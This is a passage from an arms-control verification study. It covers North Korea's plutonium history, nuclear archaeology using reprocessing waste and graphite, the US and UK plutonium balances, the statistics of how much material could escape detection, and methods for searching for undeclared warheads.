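The fuel in the reactor was another way to settle the question. If the first load had been there since 1986, its burnup should have reflected eight years of operation, not five. When North Korea prepared to unload the reactor in 1994, the IAEA asked for a few hundred rods from chosen positions. It needed to know the positions because rods near the centre had several times the burnup of rods near the edge. North Korea unloaded almost all the fuel in less than a month and instead offered samples from the storage pond, where nobody could tell which part of the reactor a rod had come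 from. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, writes that this made it "virtually impossible" to reconstruct the history of the core.

That October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for two power reactors and fuel oil. North Korea did not have to resolve the questions about its 1992 declaration until a significant part of the power-reactor project was complete. Meanwhile, it would not let the IAEA monitor the liquid waste tanks at the reprocessing plant. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, warned in 1998 that removing or altering this waste could destroy critical evidence. The freeze ended in 2003, when North Korea restarted its reactor and reprocessed the fuel it had unloaded in 1994.

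An antineutrino detector might have avoided the dispute over fuel rods. Reactors emit vast numbers of antineutrinos, particles that no practical shielding can stop. The antineutrinos' energies depend partly on how much of the reactor's power comes from plutonium. In *Antineutrino reactor safeguards*, Christensen, Huber and Jaffke (2013) modelled a five-tonne detector, assuming only the access that the IAEA had in North Korea. They concluded that two independent measurements would have shown with very high confidence whether the reactor contained a second load of fuel. Reprocessing waste also emits antineutrinos, though far fewer. In *Colloquium*, Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues (2020) judge that monitoring a known reactor this way is now feasible, but that detecting waste will need more research and may work only in some cases.

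### Reconstructing the reactor's history from a waste sample

In 1992, the inspectors compared only a few isotopes. Waste contains many others, because splitting uranium and plutonium leaves lighter elements such as barium, europium and samarium. The isotopes of these elements build up, absorb neutrons and decay at different rates, so a mixture of waste holds much more information about past operation than plutonium-240 alone.

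*Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis* (Jung, Bosse and Göttsche, 2025) presents a five-step analysis that uses this information to check a future North Korean declaration.

1. The analyst assumes a number of fuel loads. Each load has an unknown burnup and an unknown cooling time, which is the time since it left the reactor. Five loads therefore give ten unknowns.
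2. She sets a range of plausible values for each unknown, called its prior, and treats every value in the range as equally likely. The ranges can come from satellite images, operating records or the state's own declaration.
3. A computer model of the reactor predicts how much of each isotope every load would contribute to the waste. Adding up the loads gives a predicted ratio for each chosen pair of isotopes, such as barium-134 to barium-136.
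4. She compares the predictions with the measured ratios. A combination of burnups and cooling times scores highly if its predictions are close to the measurements, given an assumed error of 5 percent in each ratio.
5. The computer repeats this for a large number of combinations. The resulting probabilities for each unknown are called its posterior.

The posterior follows from Bayes' rule:

posterior probability ∝ prior probability × probability of the measured ratios

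The priors matter a great deal because Jung and colleagues estimate at least ten unknowns from only eight ratios. Many different histories might fit eight ratios, and the priors rule out those that conflict with what the inspector already knows. Jung and colleagues chose the eight with an algorithm that looks for the ratios most sensitive to burnup and cooling time.

Earlier tests on simpler cases were encouraging. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* simulates a state that declared one batch of plutonium produced ten years ago and concealed another produced 30 years ago. The analysis used five isotopes to recover the burnup and age of both batches and the proportions in which their waste had mixed. It did this without the declaration, but adding correct information about the declared batch reduced the errors for the hidden one by roughly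 30 to 50 percent.

In *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*, Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (2024) tried to identify which of three reactor types had produced each of 600 simulated samples. One answer was wrong and another was inconclusive. In a separate test on mixtures of two batches, the method sometimes failed when burnup was below 3 megawatt-days per kilogram. Yongbyon is a hard case because its fuel loads probably had burnups of only 0.2 to 0.7 megawatt-days per kilogram.

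### Tests with correct, vague and wrong information

Jung and colleagues simulated the waste from five loads of Yongbyon fuel, the first in the reactor from 1986 to 1994 and the last from 2016 to 2018. They analysed the simulated waste with three sets of priors.

The first set used realistic, narrow ranges based on what outsiders already know about the reactor. The analysis added little, giving a clear estimate of burnup only for the oldest load and a faint peak for the newest. For the other three, every value in the range remained about equally likely. Jung and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the sample is consistent with the prior information. An inspector should be more careful, because a false figure within the same narrow range would have looked just as consistent.

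With much wider ranges, the posteriors peaked clearly at the true burnup of all five loads. This result is more impressive because it shows that the ratios contain information about each load even after all the waste has mixed.

For the third set, the team deliberately shifted the burnup ranges so high that they excluded the true values. The posteriors clustered at the lower end of each range, the end nearest the true values. An inspector who saw this pattern could ask the state to explain its figures. However, this test represents a state that overstates its burnup, and a state hiding plutonium would be more likely to understate it. The posteriors should then cluster at the upper end, but the paper does not include such a test.

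The method did not recover cooling times under any of the three sets. The posteriors were nearly flat, so an inspector could not use these eight ratios to date a round of production. The 1992 americium measurements gave better information about timing, although they came from surfaces inside the plant, not from mixed waste.

### Five fuel loads or six

This kind of test can also be applied to the old dispute over whether North Korea replaced the whole core in 1989. If it did, the waste now contains six loads instead of five. Jung and colleagues simulated both histories and analysed each sample twice, once assuming five loads and once assuming six. They then compared how well each assumption predicted an isotope ratio left out of the calculation. The correct assumption predicted the ratio better for both histories.

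They combined the two analyses, giving more weight to the one that scored higher, to estimate all the plutonium the reactor had ever made.

| | Total plutonium |
|---|---|
| Before analysing the waste, with both histories equally likely | 81 ± 3 kg |
| After analysis, if the true history had five loads | 79 ± 2 kg |
| After analysis, if the true history had six loads | 83 ± 3 kg |

The true total lay well within the estimated range each time. But the analysis hardly reduced the uncertainty, and the two final ranges overlap. It is mainly useful for choosing between histories. That would help an inspector, because a secret unloading in 1989 would show that the 1992 declaration was false, even though it changes the estimated total by only about 4 kg.

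All of these data were simulated, so the results do not show how well the computer model matches the real reactor. The team also assumed that North Korea had reprocessed every load completely and put all the waste into one tank. This was not the case in 1992. Albright recalled in *Presentations by David Albright* that the plutonium isotopes in one tank did not match those in another. If North Korea had stored the waste from a secret load in a separate, hidden tank, a sample from the declared tank could fit the five-load history perfectly.

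Jung (2026), in *Nuclear archaeology with reprocessing waste*, has since taken the first steps towards testing the method on real measurements, using SFCOMPO, an international database of used-fuel composition. Jung correctly reconstructed the operating conditions of a pressurised water reactor and a Magnox reactor, the British type on which North Korea modelled its own. Individual samples of used fuel are easier to interpret than a tank of mixed waste from five or six loads, so a trial on mixed waste from a reactor with a known history would be a stronger test.

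### What the graphite could add

Inspectors could check the same reactor independently by measuring isotope ratios in its graphite. Nobody has yet taken such samples at Yongbyon, but de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt (2021), in *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology*, calculated what inspectors should expect to find. They first estimated production from the reactor's known operating periods:

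| | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Produced by 2020 | 77.0 ± 9.9 kg |
| Lost in reprocessing | −7.7 kg |
| Lost in making metal parts | −6.9 kg |
| Used in four nuclear tests | −22 kg |
| Remaining stock | 40.4 ± 8.0 kg |

The margin reflects uncertainty about the reactor's power level and how much of the time it ran. The low figure is based on operation at 20 megawatts for 70 percent of the time, and the high figure on 25 megawatts for 80 percent. If North Korea also replaced the core in 1989, the estimate of the remaining stock rises to 45.7 ± 9.5 kg.

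Boron turned out to be the best indicator, because this small reactor has not yet used up all the boron-10 in its graphite. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt give a formula that relates total plutonium to R, the ratio of boron-11 to boron-10:

plutonium in kg = 31.96 × ln(R) − 44.97

In unused graphite R is about 4, which gives a total close to zero. The model predicts that R has now reached 44.9:

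31.96 × ln(44.9) − 44.97 ≈ 77 kg

A 2 percent error in measuring the boron ratio would change this estimate by less than 1 kg, compared with 11 kg for the same error in a ratio of samarium isotopes. These figures leave out errors in the reactor model. If the overall error were between 2.5 and 6.5 percent, as in the earlier calculations for larger graphite reactors, the estimate would be off by 2 to 5 kg, still considerably better than the present margin of 9.9 kg.

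Graphite and waste analysis would complement each other. The graphite gives a good estimate of total production, while the waste may show how many loads of fuel North Korea reprocessed. The waste can also be analyzed even if the reactor is no longer intact. A state would find it hard to falsify both to support the same false history.

### Turning the uncertainty into warheads

For a country with as small a programme as North Korea's, an estimate of fissile material can put a useful limit on the number of hidden warheads. Göttsche works through an example in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, with a rough stock of 35 kg of plutonium and 750 kg of HEU. The uncertainty is 10 percent for plutonium and 20 percent for HEU, and each warhead contains either 5 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of HEU:

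plutonium: 0.10 × 35 kg = 3.5 kg, and 3.5 / 5 = 0.7 warheads

HEU: 0.20 × 750 kg = 150 kg, and 150 / 25 = 6 warheads

The total is 6.7, or about seven warheads, assuming both estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the combined figure would be about six.

The answer depends heavily on how much material North Korea needs per warhead. The same article says a moderately sophisticated design could use as little as 3 to 4 kg of plutonium or 12 to 15 kg of HEU.

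| Material per warhead | Warheads the whole stock could supply | Warheads within the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of HEU | 37 | 6.7 |
| 4 kg of plutonium or 15 kg of HEU | 59 | 10.9 |
| 3 kg of plutonium or 12 kg of HEU | 74 | 13.7 |

Better warhead designs therefore double the number of warheads that North Korea could hide, even though the measurements are just as accurate. The uncertainty stays at about 18 percent of the possible arsenal. If inspectors could examine North Korea's design records, as the IAEA examined South Africa's, they would know which row of the table to use.

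Outside estimates are less certain than this example assumes, at least for plutonium. In 2021 Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist who had visited Yongbyon several times, estimated that North Korea had 25 to 48 kg of plutonium and 600 to 950 kg of HEU. If each warhead uses either 5 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of HEU, that is enough for 29 to 48 warheads, or about nine either side of the midpoint. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt's plutonium estimate falls within Hecker's range.

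Both plutonium estimates are now out of date. Signs emerged in 2021 that the reactor had restarted, and de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt calculate that it would make about 5.6 kg of plutonium in a typical year of operation. That is roughly enough for one warhead.

HEU accounts for six of the seven warheads in Göttsche's example. Measuring Yongbyon's graphite and reprocessing waste perfectly would remove only the 0.7 of a warhead that comes from plutonium. To reduce the rest, inspectors would need evidence from North Korea's enrichment plants, including any undeclared ones.

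## Closing the account and measuring what could be hidden

An estimate of past production gives the inspector only the first entry in the account. A state also uses some plutonium and HEU in nuclear tests, loses some to waste and radioactive decay, burns some in reactors and trades some with other countries. The inspector subtracts all of this, along with whatever material she can measure outside the arsenal:

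material in weapons or missing = production − tests − waste − decay and burnup − net transfers − material measured outside weapons

She then compares the result with the amount that the state declares for its weapons. Say that a state has 30 tonnes of plutonium in weapons and wants to declare only 29. It can understate its production by a tonne or overstate its waste by a tonne:

| Tonnes of plutonium | True account | Production understated | Waste overstated |
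|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Tests | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Waste | −4 | −4 | −5 |
| Decay and burnup | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Net transfers | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Measured outside weapons | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| In weapons or missing | 30 | 29 | 29 |

Both false accounts balance. Sampling the reactors might reveal that production was understated, but it would not expose the false account in the last column, where the production figure is true. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* therefore calls for better methods of checking removals, including large measurement campaigns at waste and test sites.

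The plutonium used in nuclear tests is especially hard to check. Acton notes in *Verification issues* that a state may have accurate figures for material it has exploded, burned or thrown away, but nobody else can verify them with any accuracy. Other countries may have counted the explosions, but they could not weigh the plutonium used in each one. The United States used 3.4 tonnes of plutonium in 1,030 tests and the Nagasaki bomb, an average of 3.3 kg each. If a state with a similar history added 1 kg to its figure for every explosion, it could hide about a tonne, enough for more than 250 warheads at 4 kg each.

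### The American plutonium account

The United States has published its plutonium account twice, in a 1996 report and in the US Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012).

| Tonnes of plutonium | To 1994 | To 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Produced or acquired | 111.4 | 111.7 |
| Used in tests and war | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Discarded as waste | −3.4 | −7.8 |
| Burned in reactors or decayed | −1.6 | −1.8 |
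| Transferred abroad or to industry | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Stock that should exist | 102.3 | 97.8 |
| Stock on hand | 99.5 | 95.4 |
| Inventory difference | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The inventory difference was enough for 700 warheads in 1994 and 600 in 2009. That year, 67.7 tonnes of the stock were in the nuclear arsenal or at the Pantex warhead plant. A foreign inspector who accepted every other entry would have calculated 70.1 tonnes for that category and could not have told whether the extra 2.4 tonnes had ever existed.

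*Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the 1996 report, attributes the gap to causes such as plutonium stuck in equipment, poor instruments, unmeasured spills and rounding. About 68 percent of the gap arose before the late 1960s. The sites that handled the most plutonium also had the largest differences, as one would expect from measurement errors. Workers later recovered 0.3 tonnes while closing Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado, and 0.1 tonnes at Hanford, which shows that some of the missing plutonium was real and accounts for the fall from 2.8 to 2.4 tonnes.

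The amount written off as waste changed much more, rising from 3.4 to 7.8 tonnes, mainly because the department gave up on recovering plutonium from old process residues and threw them away. The department's separate estimate of the plutonium actually in the waste rose from 3.9 to 9.7 tonnes. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex*, an independent estimate that predates the department's 2012 report, gives a still higher figure of 12.7 tonnes. People often compare this figure with the 3.4 tonnes from 1996, but it includes about 3.7 tonnes of plutonium that the government already knew about and had not yet classed as waste. The journal article of the same title (Alvarez 2011) attributes the rest of the increase partly to better measurement of old waste.

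These revisions are large enough to erase the inventory difference. If all 9.7 tonnes had come out of the stock in the table, the difference would shrink from 2.4 to 0.5 tonnes. With 12.7 tonnes, it would become minus 2.5 tonnes, meaning that the United States had more plutonium than its records account for. Either the 12.7-tonne waste estimate is too high, or it includes plutonium that never entered the accounts, or the reactors made more than the records show.

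The waste that Rocky Flats sent to Idaho for burial between 1954 and 1970 was originally recorded as containing 332 kg of plutonium, but a later study estimated 1,101 kg. An honest owner had understated its waste, which made plutonium appear to be missing. A cheating state could instead overstate its waste. If it had buried 332 kg and claimed 1,101 kg, it could keep 769 kg, enough for 192 warheads. To disprove the claim, an inspector would have to measure plutonium scattered through waste buried half a century earlier.

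Even the published summaries contain small errors. The 1996 report lists 0.7 tonnes transferred to foreign countries and 0.1 tonnes to American industry, while the 2012 report swaps the two figures, which does not affect the total.

### Uranium, and Britain's surplus

The American account for HEU has a gap of 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235, or 128 significant quantities. The US Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* (2001) enters this gap as a removal. Its calculated stock for September 1996 matches the actual stock of 620.3 tonnes of uranium-235 in HEU only because of that entry.

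Repeating the calculation for all the uranium in the HEU, rather than just the uranium-235, gives a stock 9.6 tonnes larger than the records account for. The department blames missing records of blending at its Y-12 plant in Tennessee before 1976. The released version also omits several entries, including transfers to foreign countries. The remaining figures imply that the omitted entries come to a net 64 tonnes of uranium-235. Outsiders cannot check this amount, which is more than 2,500 significant quantities.

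Britain has more plutonium than its records account for. According to the UK government's *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, the weapons establishment at Aldermaston acquired 16.83 tonnes up to March 1999 and sent away or used 13.61. That should have left 3.22 tonnes, but the stockpile contained 3.51. The original documents for early transfers from Sellafield, the main reprocessing site, were gone, so the review had to rely on annual accounts. Another 0.37 tonnes had come from places not identified in the records. The review did not trace the plutonium back to the reactors because the records were not detailed enough.

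Britain's surplus would have made cheating easier. If Britain had hidden the extra 290 kg and declared 3.22 tonnes, its account would have balanced perfectly, and it would have had enough plutonium for 72 secret warheads. There is no sign that Britain did this, since it published the surplus itself. But a balanced account based on incomplete records is weak evidence that a declaration is complete.

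In *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, the UK Ministry of Defence doubts that any nuclear-armed state will ever be able to account for all its material "with absolute accuracy". Acton expects honest accounts to be off by at least a few percent of production. Modern bookkeeping is much more accurate, but small differences still appear every year. *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2024/25*, from the British nuclear regulator ONR, lists an apparent gain of 1.1 kg of plutonium at Sellafield.

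### How much could escape notice

A state can risk detection even if it hides less material than the margin of error. The National Research Council shows this with the example of a state that has 100 tonnes of material, which inspectors can estimate to within plus or minus 2 tonnes. This margin is two standard errors, so one standard error is 1 tonne.

Suppose the state hides m tonnes and declares 100 − m. The inspector makes her own estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low. She raises the alarm if the declaration is more than 2 tonnes below her estimate. The state therefore escapes if her estimate is less than 102 − m. Since the estimate follows a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard error of 1 tonne, the chance of this is:

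P(escape) = Φ(102 − m − 100) = Φ(2 − m)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard errors above its centre. For 0.4 tonnes, z is 1.6 and Φ(z) is 0.945.

| Amount hidden | Chance of escaping notice | Warheads at 4 kg |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 0 |
| 0.4 tonnes | 94.5% | 100 |
| 1 tonne | 84% | 250 |
| 2 tonnes | 50% | 500 |
| 3 tonnes | 16% | 750 |
| 4 tonnes | 2.3% | 1,000 |

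A state that hides the full margin of 2 tonnes has about an even chance of being caught. To be confident of escaping detection, it can hide only about a fifth of that, or 0.4 tonnes, which the National Research Council gives a 94 percent chance of going undetected. In the example, 0.4 tonnes is still enough for 100 warheads.

The inspector could lower her alarm threshold to a gap of 1 tonne. The chance of missing 0.4 tonnes would then fall to 73 percent, but she would also accuse an honest state 16 percent of the time, up from 2.3 percent. Governments would probably be reluctant to accept an audit that wrongly accused them that often.

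A clean audit is stronger evidence against a large hidden stock than against a small one. Suppose the inspector starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the state is hiding 2 tonnes. By Bayes' rule, a clean audit lowers this to about 5 percent, and an alarm raises it to 71 percent. If she instead starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the state is hiding 0.4 tonnes, enough for 100 warheads, a clean audit lowers it only to 9.7 percent.

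The calculation also assumes that the inspector's estimate has no systematic bias, but it probably has some. If lost records make her estimate a tonne too low on average, as Britain's records understated its stock, a state hiding 2 tonnes escapes detection 84 percent of the time instead of half. But the state does not know how accurate her estimate will be, so it cannot be sure how much is safe to hide. It also risks exposure by informants and intelligence, which the calculation leaves out.

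### What each country could hide

In 2005 the National Research Council judged that accounting margins were unlikely to be better than 2 percent for plutonium and 4 percent for HEU. It expressed these margins in significant quantities and then judged how many weapons each state could hide without it showing in the accounts. At 4 kg per warhead, a fifth of a 2 percent margin equals one warhead for every tonne of plutonium. The last column applies this rule to IPFM's estimates of the plutonium available for weapons at the start of 2025.

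| | Margin for plutonium and HEU, in significant quantities (2005) | Weapons that could be hidden (2005 judgement) | Warheads from plutonium alone (2025 stocks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2,000 | Several hundred | 88 |
| United States | 1,400 | Several hundred | 38 |
| France | 60 | One or two dozen | 6 |
| Britain | 50 | One or two dozen | 3 |
| China | 40 | One or two dozen | 3 |
| Pakistan | 2 | One or two at most | Less than 1 |
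| Israel, India | 1 each | One or two at most | Less than 1 each |

Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Russian Federation* lists 672 tonnes of Russian HEU available for weapons. Four percent of that is 27 tonnes, and a fifth of that 27 is 5.4 tonnes, enough for 215 warheads at 25 kg each. Including the plutonium, Russia could hide about 300 warheads, consistent with the 2005 judgement.

The figure for the United States is only an upper limit. IPFM's *Fissile material stocks* puts the world total of weapons HEU at about 1,100 tonnes, which leaves about 430 tonnes for all countries except Russia combined. If all of that were American, it would add 137 warheads to the 38 from plutonium. Britain last reported about 22 tonnes of HEU, which would add seven warheads.

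These updated figures are probably too low because they treat the error as a share of the current stock, when most of it comes from past production and losses. When a state blends 100 tonnes of well-measured HEU into reactor fuel, its stock falls by 100 tonnes, but the uncertainty about how much it originally made stays the same. Two percent of all the plutonium the United States has ever acquired is 2.2 tonnes. A fifth of that is enough for 112 warheads, about three times the figure in the table. Britain's unexplained 290 kg is 1.7 percent of what Aldermaston acquired but 9 percent of what should have been left.

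Kristensen and Korda estimate Russia's current stockpile at 4,400 warheads, so 300 hidden warheads would be about 7 percent of it. If a treaty cut the declared stockpile to 300, the same number of hidden warheads would double Russia's actual strength. An accounting error of that size hardly matters now but could block an agreement on very deep cuts.

### When declared warheads contain less than claimed

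All these calculations treat the amount of material inside declared warheads as known, but it is among the most closely guarded figures in the account, and a zero-knowledge test is designed to keep it secret.

The National Research Council describes a state that declares 500 kg of plutonium, all of it in 100 warheads, for an average of 5 kg per warhead. Suppose the inspector is certain that the state never made more than 500 kg. If each warhead contains only 4 kg, the declared warheads hold 400 kg, and the other 100 kg could be in 25 undeclared warheads.

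Inspectors could test all 100 declared warheads and find each one genuine. In the neutron test described earlier, comparing a 4 kg warhead with a 4 kg reference gives the same flat result as comparing a 5 kg warhead with a 5 kg reference.

In general, if N warheads supposedly contain d kg each but actually contain a kg, the number of hidden warheads of the same type is:

hidden warheads = N × (d − a) / a

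| Actual plutonium per warhead | Plutonium left over | Hidden warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | None | 0 |
| 4.5 kg | 50 kg | 11 |
| 4 kg | 100 kg | 25 |
| 3 kg | 200 kg | 66 |
| 2.5 kg | 250 kg | 100 |

The last row is plausible, because the National Research Council thinks the amount of plutonium may vary by a factor of two or more between designs. An attribute test could narrow the range by confirming that each warhead contains more than some minimum. With a minimum of 4.5 kg, the state could hide at most 11 warheads of this type. Raising the minimum to 4.9 kg would reduce that to two, but it would also reveal more about the design, because the inspector would then know the mass of plutonium in each warhead to within 100 grams.

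Governments have protected this information even in their most open declarations. The United States gives a single combined figure for the plutonium in its arsenal and at Pantex, so nobody can use it to calculate the average amount per warhead. Britain published the total used in its tests but said a further breakdown could reveal classified information. It also kept its lower-grade plutonium at Sellafield outside international inspection for years, because outsiders could have used the amount to estimate how much weapon-grade plutonium Britain had made.

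### Checking the mass without exposing the design

Inspectors could measure the plutonium in randomly chosen warheads behind an information barrier. In 2005 the National Research Council thought existing techniques could confirm a declared mass without revealing other details of the design, but it doubted that nuclear-armed states would accept this. It therefore suggested that states declare the plutonium mass for each type of warhead in sealed form, using a cryptographic commitment like the one described earlier. The two sides would open a figure only if both agreed, to settle a question about the declarations once arsenals were small enough for accuracy to matter.

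A state can seal a false figure, such as 5 kg when its warheads contain 4 kg, but it cannot change that figure to fit later measurements. The inspector still needs a measurement to compare with the sealed figure.

Dismantling warheads can provide this measurement. Workers take apart a large batch, convert the plutonium into plain metal or oxide and mix it together, so that the inspector can weigh it without seeing the shape or composition of any component. In the National Research Council's example, the state dismantles 50 of its 100 warheads and hands over 250 kg of plutonium. The inspector can then be reasonably confident that the other 50 contain the remaining 250 kg.

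A state whose warheads contain only 4 kg of plutonium each would recover just 200 kg from the first 50. Handing over only that amount would expose the false declaration, because it would be 50 kg short. The state could make up the difference from its hidden 100 kg, but the remaining 50 kg would be enough for only 12 secret warheads instead of 25. By the time it had dismantled all 100 warheads, it would have given up the whole reserve. Weighing pooled material therefore helps even if the inspector never detects the substitution, provided the state cannot secretly make more plutonium. But the method works slowly, and a state might keep most of its reserve for years while the early batches are processed.

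Pooling plutonium from a single type of warhead reveals the average mass for that type, since the inspector knows how many warheads went in. A state can protect that average by mixing several types, but then the inspector learns less about the warheads that remain. If the state chooses the order of dismantlement, it can start with a type that contains the declared 5 kg and leave types that contain less until last. The inspector should therefore pick the warheads at random from the whole list.

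If a zero-knowledge test confirms that the 50 remaining warheads match the 50 that went into the pool, the inspector can apply the measured average to them without learning anything more about their design. How much the state could still hide depends on how accurate the comparison is. A test that detected only differences of 800 grams or more, the amount missing from a pit in the simulations by Glaser and colleagues, could leave almost 40 kg unaccounted for across 50 warheads.

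South Africa gave inspectors its design records, which made this indirect approach unnecessary. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* suggests that a disarming North Korea might show one or more of its warheads to inspectors from nuclear-armed states, who already know how to build such weapons. States that intend to keep their arsenals are much less likely to agree.

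Even if inspectors knew the exact mass of every declared warhead, they would still be uncertain how much plutonium the state had made in total. The example assumed that it could have made at most 500 kg. With a margin of 2 percent, it might have made 510 kg, and the extra 10 kg would be enough for two warheads that weighing the declared material could not reveal.

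## Searching for undeclared warheads and deciding how much doubt to accept

Accounts of fissile material can give an inspector grounds to suspect that a state is hiding warheads or material, but they don't show where. To settle the question, she has to find the warheads or material, or somebody who knows where they are.

### Why storage is harder to find than production

Nuclear-armed states normally keep warheads in distinctive bunkers, and the National Research Council expects satellites to detect any that a declaration omits. A state trying to cheat would use a more ordinary building. Warheads are so small that a building the size of a house could hold hundreds, and storing them requires few staff and little traffic. Even when a warhead is unshielded, its neutrons and gamma rays can be detected only within about 100 metres. A detector with that range covers about 0.03 square kilometres,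 so searching all of Russia would require readings from more than 500 million places.

Hidden warheads still need some upkeep. Pomper and colleagues argued that a state could not keep a warhead outside its normal support system for more than a couple of weeks. But the National Research Council thought a state could do the upkeep without attracting attention, and Fetter (1996), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, expected it to take only a small trained team.

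This disagreement affects how much years without an incident can reassure an inspector. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a hidden store exists. If such a store had a 10 percent chance of being discovered each year, ten quiet years would lower her estimate to just under 4 percent. If the chance of discovery were only 1 percent a year, her estimate would still be about 9 percent. Fetter fears that confidence may grow over time even if the chance of discovery barely increases.

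Secret production is much easier to detect. The table shows roughly what a state would need to make ten significant quantities (80 kg of plutonium or 250 kg of HEU) a year.

| | Heat or power | Size and appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium production reactor | 250 megawatts of heat | Large, with special features and equipment |
| Gaseous diffusion plant | 14 megawatts of electricity | Very large |
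| Centrifuge plant | 0.3 megawatts of electricity | 10,000 square metres, like many commercial buildings |
| Store of finished warheads | Very little | As small as a house |

The reactor's heat output equals that of a small city, and infrared sensors on satellites can detect it. Centrifuges, which separate uranium isotopes by spinning the gas very fast, use far less energy. The National Research Council assumes that each kilogram of HEU takes 200 units of enrichment work, and each unit 50 kilowatt-hours:

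250 kg × 200 × 50 kWh = 2.5 million kWh a year, or about 285 kilowatts on average

The diffusion figure assumes 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit, a common estimate for that older process. A reactor or enrichment plant of this capacity would need 40 to 80 tonnes of natural uranium a year, so inspectors could also look for undeclared mines and mills.

In 2005 the National Research Council concluded that no state, including Russia, was likely to run a complete secret production programme for long without discovery. It was much less confident that a state would be discovered if it already had hidden plutonium or HEU, because assembling warheads from existing material requires neither a reactor nor an enrichment plant.

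### What satellites, people and samples have found

Satellites and aircraft have been most successful at finding large plants. The United States photographed Israel's Dimona reactor site during construction in the late 1950s. It also identified all of China's main production plants before they started up, although the Lanzhou plant began work years earlier than it had expected. In 1977 a Soviet satellite found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Satellites need no permission from the country below, and several arms treaties forbid states from interfering with them.

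According to the National Research Council, American intelligence learned of every known foreign weapons programme well before it produced a bomb. That record covers only the programmes that were eventually discovered. Fetter adds that the United States could not locate the sites where Iraq, South Africa and North Korea were designing weapons, but had more success finding the plants that made their fissile material. None of the successes the Council lists was the discovery of a secret store of finished warheads.

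The surest source on undeclared warheads is a person who knows about them. Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli nuclear technician, made public what he said he knew of his country's undeclared weapons work, and even Iraq and North Korea have had senior defectors. The odds of a leak depend heavily on how many people share the secret. South Africa's bomb programme employed about 1,000 people over its life, though never more than 300 at once, while a handful might be enough to look after a hidden store. If each person had a 1 percent chance of talking over ten years, independently of the others, a secret shared by 300 people would have a 95 percent chance of coming out, and one shared by ten people about a 10 percent chance.

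A treaty could improve these odds by requiring each state to pass laws that oblige citizens to report violations to an international body and protect them from punishment for doing so. Inspectors could also ask for confidential interviews with people who worked on the programme, as they did in South Africa. Both measures depend on the state's cooperation. Fetter puts little faith in them where governments routinely punish dissent, and notes that even the United States has kept some important secrets for a very long time.

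Environmental samples can expose production that a host denies. Inspectors wipe a cloth or filter paper over a wall or a piece of equipment and analyse the particles in a laboratory. Such samples helped expose North Korea's false declaration in 1992 and revealed highly enriched uranium in an Iranian centrifuge plant. Inspectors have to be inside the building or close to it to collect the samples.

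Sampling the air over a wide area requires only a network of stations, but it works much better for detecting plutonium production than uranium enrichment. Reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is very hard to contain. A 1999 study for the IAEA looked at a million square kilometres of the Middle East, concentrating on the 15 percent with roads, power lines and towns nearby. It estimated that 26 stations would have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting a small reprocessing plant across 85 percent of that smaller area. The same stations would cover only 2 percent of it for a centrifuge plant enriching uranium, even at the highest estimate of the plant's emissions. A sealed warhead in storage gives off practically nothing the stations could collect.

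### How Iraq changed the inspectors' task

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running an extensive nuclear weapons programme while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and under IAEA inspection. Iraq had not yet made a weapon or a significant amount of fissile material. The IAEA had been checking the material Iraq declared, but the most important work went on at undeclared sites.

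The agency's standard agreement, the comprehensive safeguards agreement, was not designed to find such sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites experts who believe its negotiators had counted on national intelligence agencies to detect and report secret plants. But Fetter writes that if governments had any information about Iraq's programme before the war, they did not share it with the IAEA.

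After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors powers far beyond the IAEA's usual ones. Fetter reported in 1996 that the inspectors were confident they had found every significant facility, despite Iraq's attempts at concealment. Inspectors with such powers can therefore come close to establishing that a declaration is complete, even against a state's will, but few governments would accept those powers unless they had lost a war.

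For other countries, IAEA members negotiated the Model Additional Protocol in 1996 and 1997. A state that adopts it must also report its uranium mines, its centrifuge factories, its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the other buildings on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country. If the state cannot provide access to such a location, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them by other means, such as allowing samples to be taken nearby. Over half of the treaty's members without nuclear weapons had adopted the protocol by the time of Baker's review.

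Governments and lawyers disagree about whether the IAEA must also check that declarations are complete in countries that have not adopted the Additional Protocol. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, which suggests that inspectors should look for undeclared material too. The agency acted on this broad reading in 1993, when it asked for a special inspection in North Korea, and its board endorsed the reading in 1995. On the narrow reading, a state has agreed only to the procedures in its safeguards agreement, most of which concern declared material. It has no further obligation unless it adopts the protocol.

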